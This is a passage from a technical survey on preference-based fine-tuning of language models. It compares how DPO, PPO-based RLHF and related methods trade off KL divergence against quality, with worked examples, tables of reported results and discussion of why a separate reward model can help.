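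The researchers fitted the formula for PPO to these win rates, treating them as the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as PPO's formula. The results support plotting quality against √KL and expecting a single peak, but they don't show that DPO follows PPO's formula specifically. The formula also can't hold at very high KL, because it falls without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

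Some of the preferred responses' loss of probability occurred while win rates were still rising, so that loss alone does not explain the later fall. When the reference has trained on the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), the negative of the forward KL. It starts at zero and has to become negative as the policy moves away from the reference. Plotted against the square root of the forward KL, win rates again rose before they fell.

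### Is the policy just learning to write longer responses?

People often prefer longer summaries, and DPO can exaggerate this preference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues therefore repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO runs with a length correction in the training objective. This changed the frontier but didn't remove the fall in quality, and may have made it worse. The corrected model had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than ordinary DPO in the part of the plot with a lower KL constraint.

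They also measured how well a response's length alone predicted its log-ratio. Length was a better predictor in the smallest model and, at every model size, when the KL budget was small. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features such as length. If so, two policies at different KLs may differ in what they have learned from the preferences as well as in how strongly they apply it.

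Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the fall in quality to DPO's loss, which lets probability move to responses outside the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit this without generating new responses. It divides each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference, then multiplies each pair's loss by the ratios for its two responses. If both responses are now a tenth as probable as under the reference, the pair has a weight of 0.01, so training concentrates on pairs that the current policy might still generate. A cap on the weights prevents a few pairs from dominating.

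Nguyen and colleagues report that this weighting reduced over-optimization, especially when regularization was weak, and worked better than other methods designed to do the same. But weighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks, so it only partly substitutes for online samples.

### Different losses peak at the same KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, tested whether the location of the peak depends on the loss. DPO, IPO and SLiC all minimize the average of some function f(βh), and the functions differ mainly in what happens after a pair is in the right order:

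| Loss | f(z), with z = βh | Effect on a pair once z exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | Keeps raising z, more and more weakly |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | Keeps raising z, more and more weakly |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | Keeps raising z, more and more weakly |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | None |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | None |
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1)² | Lowers z back towards 1 |

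A large gold model relabeled the summarization data and judged each policy against a strong opponent, as in the comparison of online and offline training. For each loss, the researchers trained policies offline with a range of β values and two learning rates, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

All six losses gave similar curves of win rate against KL, which peaked at about the same win rate and KL but at different values of β. The two squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. These best values are rough, and in another breakdown of the DPO runs, a β of about 1 looked best overall.

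The factor σ(−βh) in DPO's gradient explains why the same β can affect DPO and IPO differently. With β = 1, the factor is still 0.27 at h = 1, so DPO keeps separating the two responses. IPO with the same β has already reached its target at h = 1 and would reverse any further increase in h. With β = 10, DPO's factor at h = 1 is only 0.00005, and training has almost stopped. DPO therefore needs a larger β than IPO to stay equally close to the reference.

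Training time matters as well. For DPO, checkpoints from runs with different values of β formed one continuous curve of win rate against KL. Runs with a small β quickly reached high KL and poor quality, while runs with a very large β stayed too close to the reference model to reach the peak win rate. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that PPO's KL penalty acts like early stopping. In both cases, KL predicted quality much better than the nominal penalty did.

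The best β varied even for the same loss. When the researchers trained on the original human labels and used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The labels, judge and opponent had all changed, so it isn't clear which of them changed the best β.

For these reasons, realized KL is a better basis than β for comparing methods. At the same β, one loss may produce a policy near its peak quality and another a policy well past its peak. Realized KL is defined the same way for every method because it depends only on the trained policy and the reference.

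### Can a changing penalty move the curve?

If the choice of loss mostly moves DPO along one curve, changing the penalty during training might raise the curve. Replacing the reference with a more recent policy improved offline training in several of the earlier experiments, but those experiments didn't compare policies at the same KL.

Gorbatovski et al. (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did measure the policy's distance from the original SFT model. Their method, TR-DPO, either copies the policy into the reference at regular intervals or blends a fraction of the policy's weights into it at every step. Updating the reference resets the log-ratios, which they argue helps a policy recover once it has started assigning less probability to the dataset's responses.

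The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, correctness and harmlessness. TR-DPO's ratings were higher than DPO's at the same KL from the SFT model.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared TR-DPO with a more selective method, ε-DPO, which keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β separately for each pair. At each step it estimates how well the policy would separate the two responses if β were slightly smaller or slightly larger. It can do this without training more models, because the exact solution for one β determines the solution for any other:

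π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_β(y|x)^λ · π_ref(y|x)^(1 − λ)

In practice, ε-DPO treats the current policy as π_β and applies the formula token by token. If separation improves steadily as β falls, the pair's loss uses β/(1 + ε). If it improves steadily as β rises, the loss uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. With ε = 0.01, β changes by about 1% per step, but it could more than double in 100 steps if every pair moved it upwards.

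Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset with DPO, ε-DPO and both versions of TR-DPO, using β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They used PairRM, a small model that ranks responses, to compare the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. TR-DPO led to higher KL than the other two methods, and its win rate was lower than ε-DPO's at the same KL. The best ε-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the best DPO policy.

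This is some evidence that adapting the penalty can raise the curve, while updating the reference on a fixed schedule uses KL less efficiently. It doesn't contradict the TR-DPO result, since TR-DPO could be better than DPO at a given KL and still worse than ε-DPO. But the frontier was measured at only four values of β per method, using one small model and an automatic judge. Lee and colleagues also don't say whether the KL in this comparison is forward or reverse, and they use forward KL elsewhere in the paper.

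Benchmark scores without KL give a less clear ranking. On AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, compared with 43.5% for the better TR-DPO version and 40.3% for DPO. On the ordinary win rate, which doesn't correct for length, both TR-DPO versions beat ε-DPO by about two points.

A moving reference can also make a frontier hard to interpret. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that DAR, an online method, gets more reward for less KL than other online methods. DAR regularizes the policy towards a mixture of the initial policy and the current one, and its plotted KL is a matching mixture of the distances to those two policies. The distance to the current policy is usually much smaller, so the plot doesn't show that DAR would also be ahead at equal realized KL from the initial policy.

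### Rankings can reverse

Once quality can fall, the better of two methods may depend on where a comparison takes place. Suppose two methods both follow Gao and colleagues' formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for method A, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.3 for method B:

| KL (nats) | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 28 | 0.88 | 1.59 |

Method A improves faster at first but over-optimizes sooner, so it would do better than method B in an experiment at a KL of 4 nats and worse in one at 16 nats. Both results would be correct, but neither would hold over the whole range.

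The choice also depends on the developer's KL limit. Someone who needs to stay within 4 nats should use A. With a limit of 28 nats, a developer using A could stop at 7.4 nats and keep a gain of 1.36 instead of training further and ending with 0.88. The fair comparison is therefore between 1.36 and B's 1.59, because comparing the two final checkpoints would exaggerate B's advantage.

The same problem affects comparisons of DPO and PPO that report one win rate for each. A DPO policy with a small β may be well past its peak quality by the end of an epoch, and an earlier checkpoint might have done better against the same PPO policy. But if PPO's quality peaks at a higher KL than DPO's, a comparison restricted to low KL could favor DPO even if PPO's best policy is better.

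## Why does β limit PPO's KL more reliably than DPO's?

Realized KL is the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model over responses sampled from the policy. PPO computes these log-ratios on newly sampled responses during training and multiplies them by β, so it penalizes an estimate of the realized KL. DPO does not penalize such an estimate, because its β multiplies the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in a stored pair.

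### PPO's penalty and its controller

If a PPO update makes the policy more likely to write a kind of response that the reference almost never gives, the next batch will probably contain some of these responses. Each will have a large log-ratio, so the KL penalty will lower its reward. PPO can miss a response that the policy writes once in 100,000 samples, but such a response usually adds very little to the KL.

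A fixed β also implies a ceiling. The reference has a KL of zero from itself, so its value on the shared objective is just its average reward. Any policy that does at least as well on that objective must satisfy

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (average reward of π − average reward of π_ref) / β

If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL can't exceed 20 nats as long as PPO finishes no worse on its own objective than it started. This holds even if PPO doesn't find the optimal policy.

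KL can still vary a lot below the ceiling. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusts β towards a target KL:

e_t = clip((KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces the error to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles in 35 steps. When the KL is below the target, β falls and the policy can move further. In one experiment, five runs with different random seeds all had a target of 8 nats.

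The controller doesn't guarantee that the KL stays at its target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with PPO, starting from a β between 0.2 and 0.4, and still discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20 nats. In the researchers' experience, higher KLs went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. According to Lambert, recipes that keep the penalty now usually use a small fixed β instead of a controller, and developers still watch the KL during training.

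DPO has adaptive versions too, but they don't necessarily measure KL. ε-DPO, from Lee and colleagues, adjusts β using only the two stored responses in each pair, with no samples from the policy.

### What the DPO loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on h, the difference between a pair's two log-ratios. If both log-ratios fall by 5, each response becomes about 150 times less probable, but the loss stays the same. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on which ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) similarly argues that the DPO and IPO losses control the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how close each one stays to its reference probability.

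Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a minimal example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons of y₁ and y₂, and each response wins one. The total loss is −log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh), which is lowest at h = 0 for every β. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, h is zero whenever the policy also gives them equal probability, however much it gives y₃.

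| Policy's probabilities for y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss per comparison | KL, uniform reference (nats) | KL, reference gives y₃ 0.001 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.667 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.001 |
| 0, 0, 1 (a limit) | 0.693 | 1.099 | 6.908 |

The last row is a limit because a response with zero probability has no finite log-ratio. A policy such as (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) has the same loss as the others. As the reference's probability for y₃ approaches zero, the KL in that row grows without bound while the loss stays at 0.693, whatever the value of β. Under PPO with β = 0.1, by contrast, if the reference gave y₃ a probability of 0.001, the KL penalty would subtract about 0.69 from the reward each time a policy close to (0, 0, 1) wrote y₃.

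The general argument uses linear algebra. Let v be a vector containing the policy's log-ratio for every possible prompt and response. Each comparison is a vector of the same length, with 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix Q, then Qv lists the h values for the whole dataset, and the loss depends on v only through Qv. Adding any vector u with Qu = 0 to v therefore leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null space of Q, which is enormous because there are far more possible responses than comparisons.

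Lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in an isolated pair by the same amount leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and so does raising the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. Combining the two changes keeps the total probability at one, so any optimum of the loss can be turned into infinitely many others that favor unseen responses. The contradictory labels in the example only ensure that the loss has a finite optimum, and both responses can be shifted together whatever the labels are.

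A neural network can't adjust the probability of each response independently, so the null space overstates how freely the network can change. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with three choices at each step and a single preference pair. Whether trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC, the network assigned substantial probability to some sequences outside the pair, while both sequences in the pair became less probable.

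That can be harmless or even useful if the network generalizes well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 responses described by 16 features, with preferences over only 50 of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. They then simulated 500 responses with no shared features and preferences over half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the preferences carried no information about which of those were good.

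### Certain labels leave no finite optimum

Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so the loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling however large h gets. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that if one response is certain to win, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, so the rejected response's probability must fall to zero relative to the preferred one's, whatever the value of β. Label noise prevents this only if the same pair has conflicting labels or the network treats similar pairs alike.

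β still affects how quickly the gradient fades as h grows, but the gradient never reaches zero. The final KL therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

Fitting a reward model to the same labels also pushes its score gaps to widen without limit. In RLHF, however, the developer stops training the reward model while its scores are finite, and PPO's β then limits the KL for those scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, with the observation that removing the learned reward removes a source of regularization. IPO's squared loss restores a finite target for h, but it still allows the probabilities of both responses in a pair to fall.

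### How much must the reference cover?

Song and colleagues turned these concerns into a formal comparison of DPO and RLHF. Their analysis depends on coverage, which here means a limit on how much more probable a policy can make any response than the reference did. Global coverage requires one constant C such that

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy, prompt and response. Partial coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL of the reference.

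Global coverage is a strict requirement. A policy could put all its probability on the reference's least likely response, so C must be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous even for short texts. C is finite for any language model that gives every token some probability, but a guarantee multiplied by such a large constant is too loose to be useful.

Song and colleagues assume for both methods that the learned reward has a small mean squared error, ε, on the reference policy's responses. DPO's learned reward is the one implied by the policy's log-ratios. Under global coverage with constant C, DPO's shortfall on the shared objective is at most proportional to C√ε. Without global coverage, a policy can meet the accuracy condition and still have infinite KL from the reference. RLHF needs only partial coverage because, when the reward model's scores lie between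 −R and R, the optimal policy for those scores has a KL below 2R/β.

The proof for DPO again uses three responses, and the reference gives y₃ zero probability. Suppose the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. This doesn't change the DPO loss, because the error cancels in the difference between the two rewards. At β = 0.1, both responses have e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of their ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% can go to y₃, which makes the KL infinite.

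Real language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of e^(−100), which is plausible for a specific 50-token response, the 9.5% would add about 9 nats to the KL. The paper's appendix has an argument about forward KL that involves no zero probabilities. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reference gives one response a probability of 1 in 10,000. The implied reward is 10 points too high for that response and exact for all others. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the policy writes that response almost every time, and its realized KL is about 9.2 nats.

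These worst-case results show that a bad policy can meet the accuracy condition, not that DPO training will find it. The guarantee for RLHF assumes exact optimization, which PPO doesn't achieve, and a bounded reward model. Without that bound, a reward model could score y₃ infinitely high and RLHF would fail in the same way. Song and colleagues consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas DPO's log-ratios have no comparable limit. Even with a bounded KL, the partial coverage constant can be exponentially large, so the guarantee for RLHF may be weak.

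### Adding an online KL penalty to DPO

If DPO's trouble is that it never measures KL on its own responses, adding that measurement should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

DPO loss + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and estimates the KL from two new responses to each prompt. No reward model or person judges the new responses, so they add no information about quality.

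The experiment used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Song and colleagues trained no PPO policy and instead refer to *REBEL* (2024), which introduces another online method in a similar setup. *REBEL* also tested iterative DPO, which trains on pairs from the current policy, labeled using reward model scores minus a KL penalty. DPO's β and PPO's penalty coefficient were both 0.05.

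| Method | Source | 1.4B: reward | 1.4B: win rate | 1.4B: KL (nats) | 2.8B: reward | 2.8B: win rate | 2.8B: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Song and colleagues | 0.16 | 42.2% | 44.9 | 2.43 | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| HyPO | Song and colleagues | 0.37 | 46.4% | 27.1 | 2.51 | 50.5% | 49.0 |
| DPO | *REBEL* | 0.10 | 42.7% | 29.6 | 2.40 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | *REBEL* | 1.73 | 47.2% | 29.7 | 2.37 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
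| PPO | *REBEL* | 1.74 | 51.7% | 29.3 | 2.37 | 67.4% | 27.2 |

HyPO's KL was 40% lower than DPO's with the smaller model and 29% lower with the larger one, and its average reward and win rate were higher with both. The drop in KL is far larger than the variation between the three random seeds, but the smaller model's four-point gain in win rate is less certain because each method's standard deviation was about 2.5 points. The larger model also stayed closer to the reference with HyPO than with DPO when trained for five epochs.

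This supports the theory's prediction about KL, but it doesn't show that HyPO has a better frontier. Song and colleagues didn't report DPO at other values of β. A larger β or an earlier stop might also have lowered DPO's KL, and at 69 nats DPO could have been past its best quality. HyPO also took longer because of its online samples, at four to five hours compared with one to two for DPO.

The PPO results suggest that controlling KL solves only part of the problem. With the smaller model, HyPO and PPO had similar KLs, but PPO's win rate was five points higher. Within *REBEL*, offline DPO and PPO had almost the same KL at this size, and PPO's win rate was nine points higher. This is some of the most direct evidence that PPO can beat DPO at equal KL on summarization. PPO's higher reward is weaker evidence because PPO was trained on the same reward model that scored the outputs.

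With the larger model, the same β gave DPO more than twice PPO's KL. Iterative DPO uses the same logistic loss but ended close to PPO, so the loss alone doesn't explain the gap. DPO also exceeded the ceiling from the start of this section. It raised the average reward by 2.78 from the SFT model's −0.38, which at β = 0.05 puts its ceiling at about 56 nats. Its KL was 64.3 nats, so it did worse than the SFT model on the shared objective, at least when this reward model supplies the rewards. PPO's KL was well below its ceiling of 55 nats.

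Comparisons across the two papers are rough, because their DPO runs differ by 15 nats of KL with the smaller model and by nine points in win rate with the larger one. *REBEL* also lists a sampling temperature of 0.1. If the researchers used it to estimate KL, its KL figures describe nearly deterministic responses instead of ordinary samples from the policy.

### When the reference prefers the rejected response

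Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share an objective only if the reference is good enough. For a pair of responses, let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The exact solution gives the ideal policy

δ_π* = δ_ref + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

The condition is that δ_π* must be positive for every pair in the dataset, meaning the ideal policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. If the reference makes the rejected response about 150 times as probable as the preferred one, δ_ref is −5. With a reward gap of 0.3 and β = 0.1, δ_π* is −5 + 0.3/0.1 = −2, so the ideal policy still makes the rejected response about seven times as probable.

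Yang and colleagues say that the methods then have different targets. RLHF's target is δ = −2, while the DPO loss keeps falling as δ rises. They also describe a practical failure in which the gradient fades as h grows, so the policy improves on the reference but stalls before δ reaches zero. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, even though its loss has fallen.

The stalling is plausible, but the condition doesn't mark where the two objectives differ. If each pair has one certain label, the DPO loss keeps falling as δ rises, even when the condition holds. If the labels instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.3 means people choose the higher-reward response 57% of the time, and the DPO loss averaged over those labels is lowest at δ = −2, which is also RLHF's target. The condition therefore identifies pairs that remain in the wrong order at the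 optimum of the shared objective, for PPO as well as DPO, because reversing them would increase KL too much.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found a similar limit for IPO. If δ_ref is below −1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.1, the threshold is −5.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7, so the reference model's preference nearly always determined the sign. Many of the violations may be pairs in which people preferred the longer response, since longer responses usually have a much lower total probability. The high violation rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reference model was poor.

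The researchers also made the reference worse on purpose by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then trained it on the remaining pairs with DPO or with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). CPO adds a margin to the DPO loss, which keeps the gradient strong until the preferred response is further ahead. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and correct for length:

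| Share of data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO's lead was much larger here than with the original reference, where it won 26.6% to DPO's 25.1% under a different judge. During training, many pairs stalled under DPO with δ just below zero, while CPO moved most of them above zero. This is good evidence that DPO has trouble recovering from a bad reference. It is weak evidence on whether RLHF would do better, since the experiment included no PPO runs. The paper also doesn't report KL, and CPO may have won by moving further from the bad reference.

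### β still orders DPO's KL

In practice, β does affect how far DPO moves from the reference. Across three model sizes and three losses, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a smaller β clearly led to a higher KL at the end of training. This is compatible with their null-space argument. Training starts at the reference, and a larger β makes the gradient fade sooner. With the same data, learning rate and number of steps, a larger β therefore tends to leave the policy closer to the reference, even though distant policies have the same loss.

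But the same β can correspond to very different KLs in different setups, so a value tuned on one model is a poor guide to the KL of another. In *REBEL*, DPO's KL rose from 29.6 to 64.3 nats when the model doubled in size, while PPO's barely changed. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the smallest model moved furthest from the reference model.

A developer who wants a DPO policy at a particular KL can sample a few hundred responses from each checkpoint, estimate the KL and stop training near the target. This needs no reward model and takes little compute compared with generating responses throughout training. Stopping this way controls how far the policy moves, but not which unseen responses gain probability.

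## Why might a separate reward model help when both methods use the same data?

When RLHF and DPO use the same preference pairs, neither the reward model nor the responses it scores can add information about people's preferences. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that calculations on a dataset can lose information about its source but never add any. Yet on summarization, policies trained with a reward model have done better than DPO policies at similar KL.

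Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They favor the idea that judging a response is often simpler to learn than writing one.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Under ideal conditions, training through a reward model changes nothing. DPO treats a policy as a reward function, β log(π/π_ref). Suppose that the reward network can represent exactly the rewards that have this form. Both methods then search the same set of functions with the same loss on the same pairs, so the reward that fits best is β log(π_DPO/π_ref). Putting it into the exact solution of the shared objective gives

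π_ref(y|x) · exp(log(π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))) = π_DPO(y|x)

Reinforcement learning therefore returns the DPO policy if it finds the exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues proved that this holds regardless of the number of pairs or their coverage. If several policies fit the pairs equally well, both methods have the same set of optima, though they may reach different ones in training.

The condition is not far-fetched, since developers often build the reward model from the same network and checkpoint as the policy.

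### Same pairs, different results

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used Reddit summaries and Pythia models. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. For what they call online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones:

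| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the SFT policy took as many gradient steps as one epoch of DPO, but its win rate was about six points higher. The researchers sampled the summaries only once, before training on them, so the gain didn't come from feedback on new responses as the policy changed.

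They didn't report KL. The nominal β was 0.05 throughout, but online DPO computed its log-ratios at the low temperature used for sampling, so the same β may have restrained it differently.

### Testing the rival explanations

A separate reward model may help because extra samples make the optimization easier, even if they are redundant in principle. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate by only about half a point.

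The gap between ordinary and online DPO didn't depend on varied data, which could benefit reward models more than policies. It remained on a narrower dataset built from the SFT policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Ordinary DPO on these pairs won 56.8% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%.

However, the same experiment complicates the case for the reward model. Online DPO from the SFT policy won 58.8%, only two points more than ordinary DPO. Most of the earlier six-point gap disappeared once both methods trained on the SFT policy's summaries, so much of it may have been due to the source of the summaries. A second round produced the larger gain, but it used the DPO policy as its reference and could have moved further from the SFT model.

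Poor control of KL is a third possible explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that it can't be the full explanation, partly because online and offline DPO used the same regularizer. This is weak evidence without KL measurements.

The researchers couldn't rule out a fourth explanation, that reward models generalize better. On held-out pairs, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, a policy trained as a reward model without a reference had 0.567, and the reward implied by DPO had 0.526. The models ranked in the same order when each was used to select the best of many sampled summaries. Tang and colleagues also found that proxy preference models classified pairs better than policies did. But the reward model's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which could account for part of the difference. It is also unclear why reward models would generalize better.

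### Why judging can be simpler than writing

A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. Suppose a summary earns a reward of 1 if it ends with the writer's main question and 0 otherwise. The reward model only has to detect that ending, but the policy also has to choose an opening that makes it likely. The reference policy ends with that question 10% of the time after opening A and 50% of the time after opening B.

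The ideal policy also multiplies each opening's probability under the reference by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's continuations, then rescales. At β = 0.5, the factor is 0.9 + 0.1e², or 1.64, for A and 0.5 + 0.5e², or 4.19, for B. These factors depend on how the reference tends to continue from each opening as well as on the reward. DPO has to fit this more complicated function directly to the preference pairs.

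Swamy and colleagues call this difference in difficulty a generation–verification gap. They argue that neural networks usually need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could represent much more complicated ones. Reward training would then tend to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning would find a policy that is optimal for it. DPO searches among all policies. They proved that RLHF, when its reward model is restricted to a set of simple rewards, selects the best-fitting policy from only those that are optimal for a reward in that set.

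A separate reward model could help without violating the data processing inequality. It adds no information about preferences, but it favors simple rewards, which helps if people's preferences are simple. An ideal learner could use the same assumption without a reward model, but ordinary DPO training doesn't.

Three tests in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* support this account. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected among them about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one, whereas making the policy larger improved the results. This suggests that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.

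The second test shortened the task to two-word summaries, for which planning ahead hardly matters. Online DPO's win rate was only slightly higher than DPO's, at 23.2% versus 21.9%. However, far fewer two-word summaries are possible, so coverage should also be less of a problem.

In the third experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary that the models couldn't see. Judging a summary is then no easier than writing one, because anyone who knew what the human summary said could write it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and DPO 0.354. But a reward model that can't predict the hidden summary would be a poor guide under any theory, so this result isn't specific evidence for the generation–verification gap.

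### What if the networks can't represent the truth?

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extended the equivalence result to networks that are too limited. They assumed unlimited comparisons between the reference's responses and exact optimization, and compared policies on the shared objective with the true reward and a fixed β:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the ideal policy? | Better method |
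|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both are ideal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and both represent the same rewards | Equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one represents more rewards than the other | Either |

If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts preferences between responses sampled from the reference model, and this policy may score lower on the objective. Shi and colleagues found an example where online DPO also falls short, even with a sampling scheme that makes its loss approximate the objective.

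DPO does better when the reward model is inaccurate, because it can recover the ideal policy directly from the preferences. RLHF would still optimize the wrong reward, even with perfect optimization. This could matter when developers use a small reward model to save computation, though the summarization results suggest that a small one is sometimes enough.

The researchers tested these cases with GPT-2-large, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF with the true reward did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and also when they limited both models. But online DPO, as the paper defines it, receives true preferences between its own new responses. In the last two comparisons, it may therefore have benefited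 from better information as well as from avoiding a weak reward model.

Shi and colleagues interpret the original DPO paper's frontier as another case of a weak reward model, since PPO's reward model was trained for only three epochs. A weak reward model can't explain why DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### When comparisons are scarce

Even if a reward model and a DPO policy can both represent the correct solution, the reward model may need fewer comparisons to learn it. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. When choosing the first token, the ideal policy must also account for the second token's likely reward, which can make all d features relevant.

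With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error on reward differences is at most of the order √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least of the order d/n. With 10,000 features (d), 10 of them relevant (k), and 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.03 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With ten million comparisons, they are 0.003 and 0.001, so they no longer show that the reward model is better. The proven advantage applies when comparisons are scarce relative to the number of features. It also requires training the reward model with a penalty that favors rewards with few relevant features, and ordinary reward models are trained without one.

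The researchers also trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons. The reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implied reward as the data became scarcer, whether the labels marked the safer response or the better one overall.

### Absolute rewards without online samples

If a reward model provides a better training signal, an offline method might benefit from it too. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduced QRPO, a method that trains on each response's reward separately instead of on pairs of responses.

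Z(x) is again the obstacle because it no longer cancels. It is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate this average. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, estimating Z(x) reasonably well would take about 10^40 samples.

QRPO avoids this by replacing the reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference's responses that score no higher. If the rewards are continuous, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference, so Z is known exactly:

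Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The loss for each response is

(q − β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. Training therefore raises the probability of responses in the top 23% of the reference's distribution and lowers the probability of the rest. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss gives each response its own target, so it changes when the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same amount.

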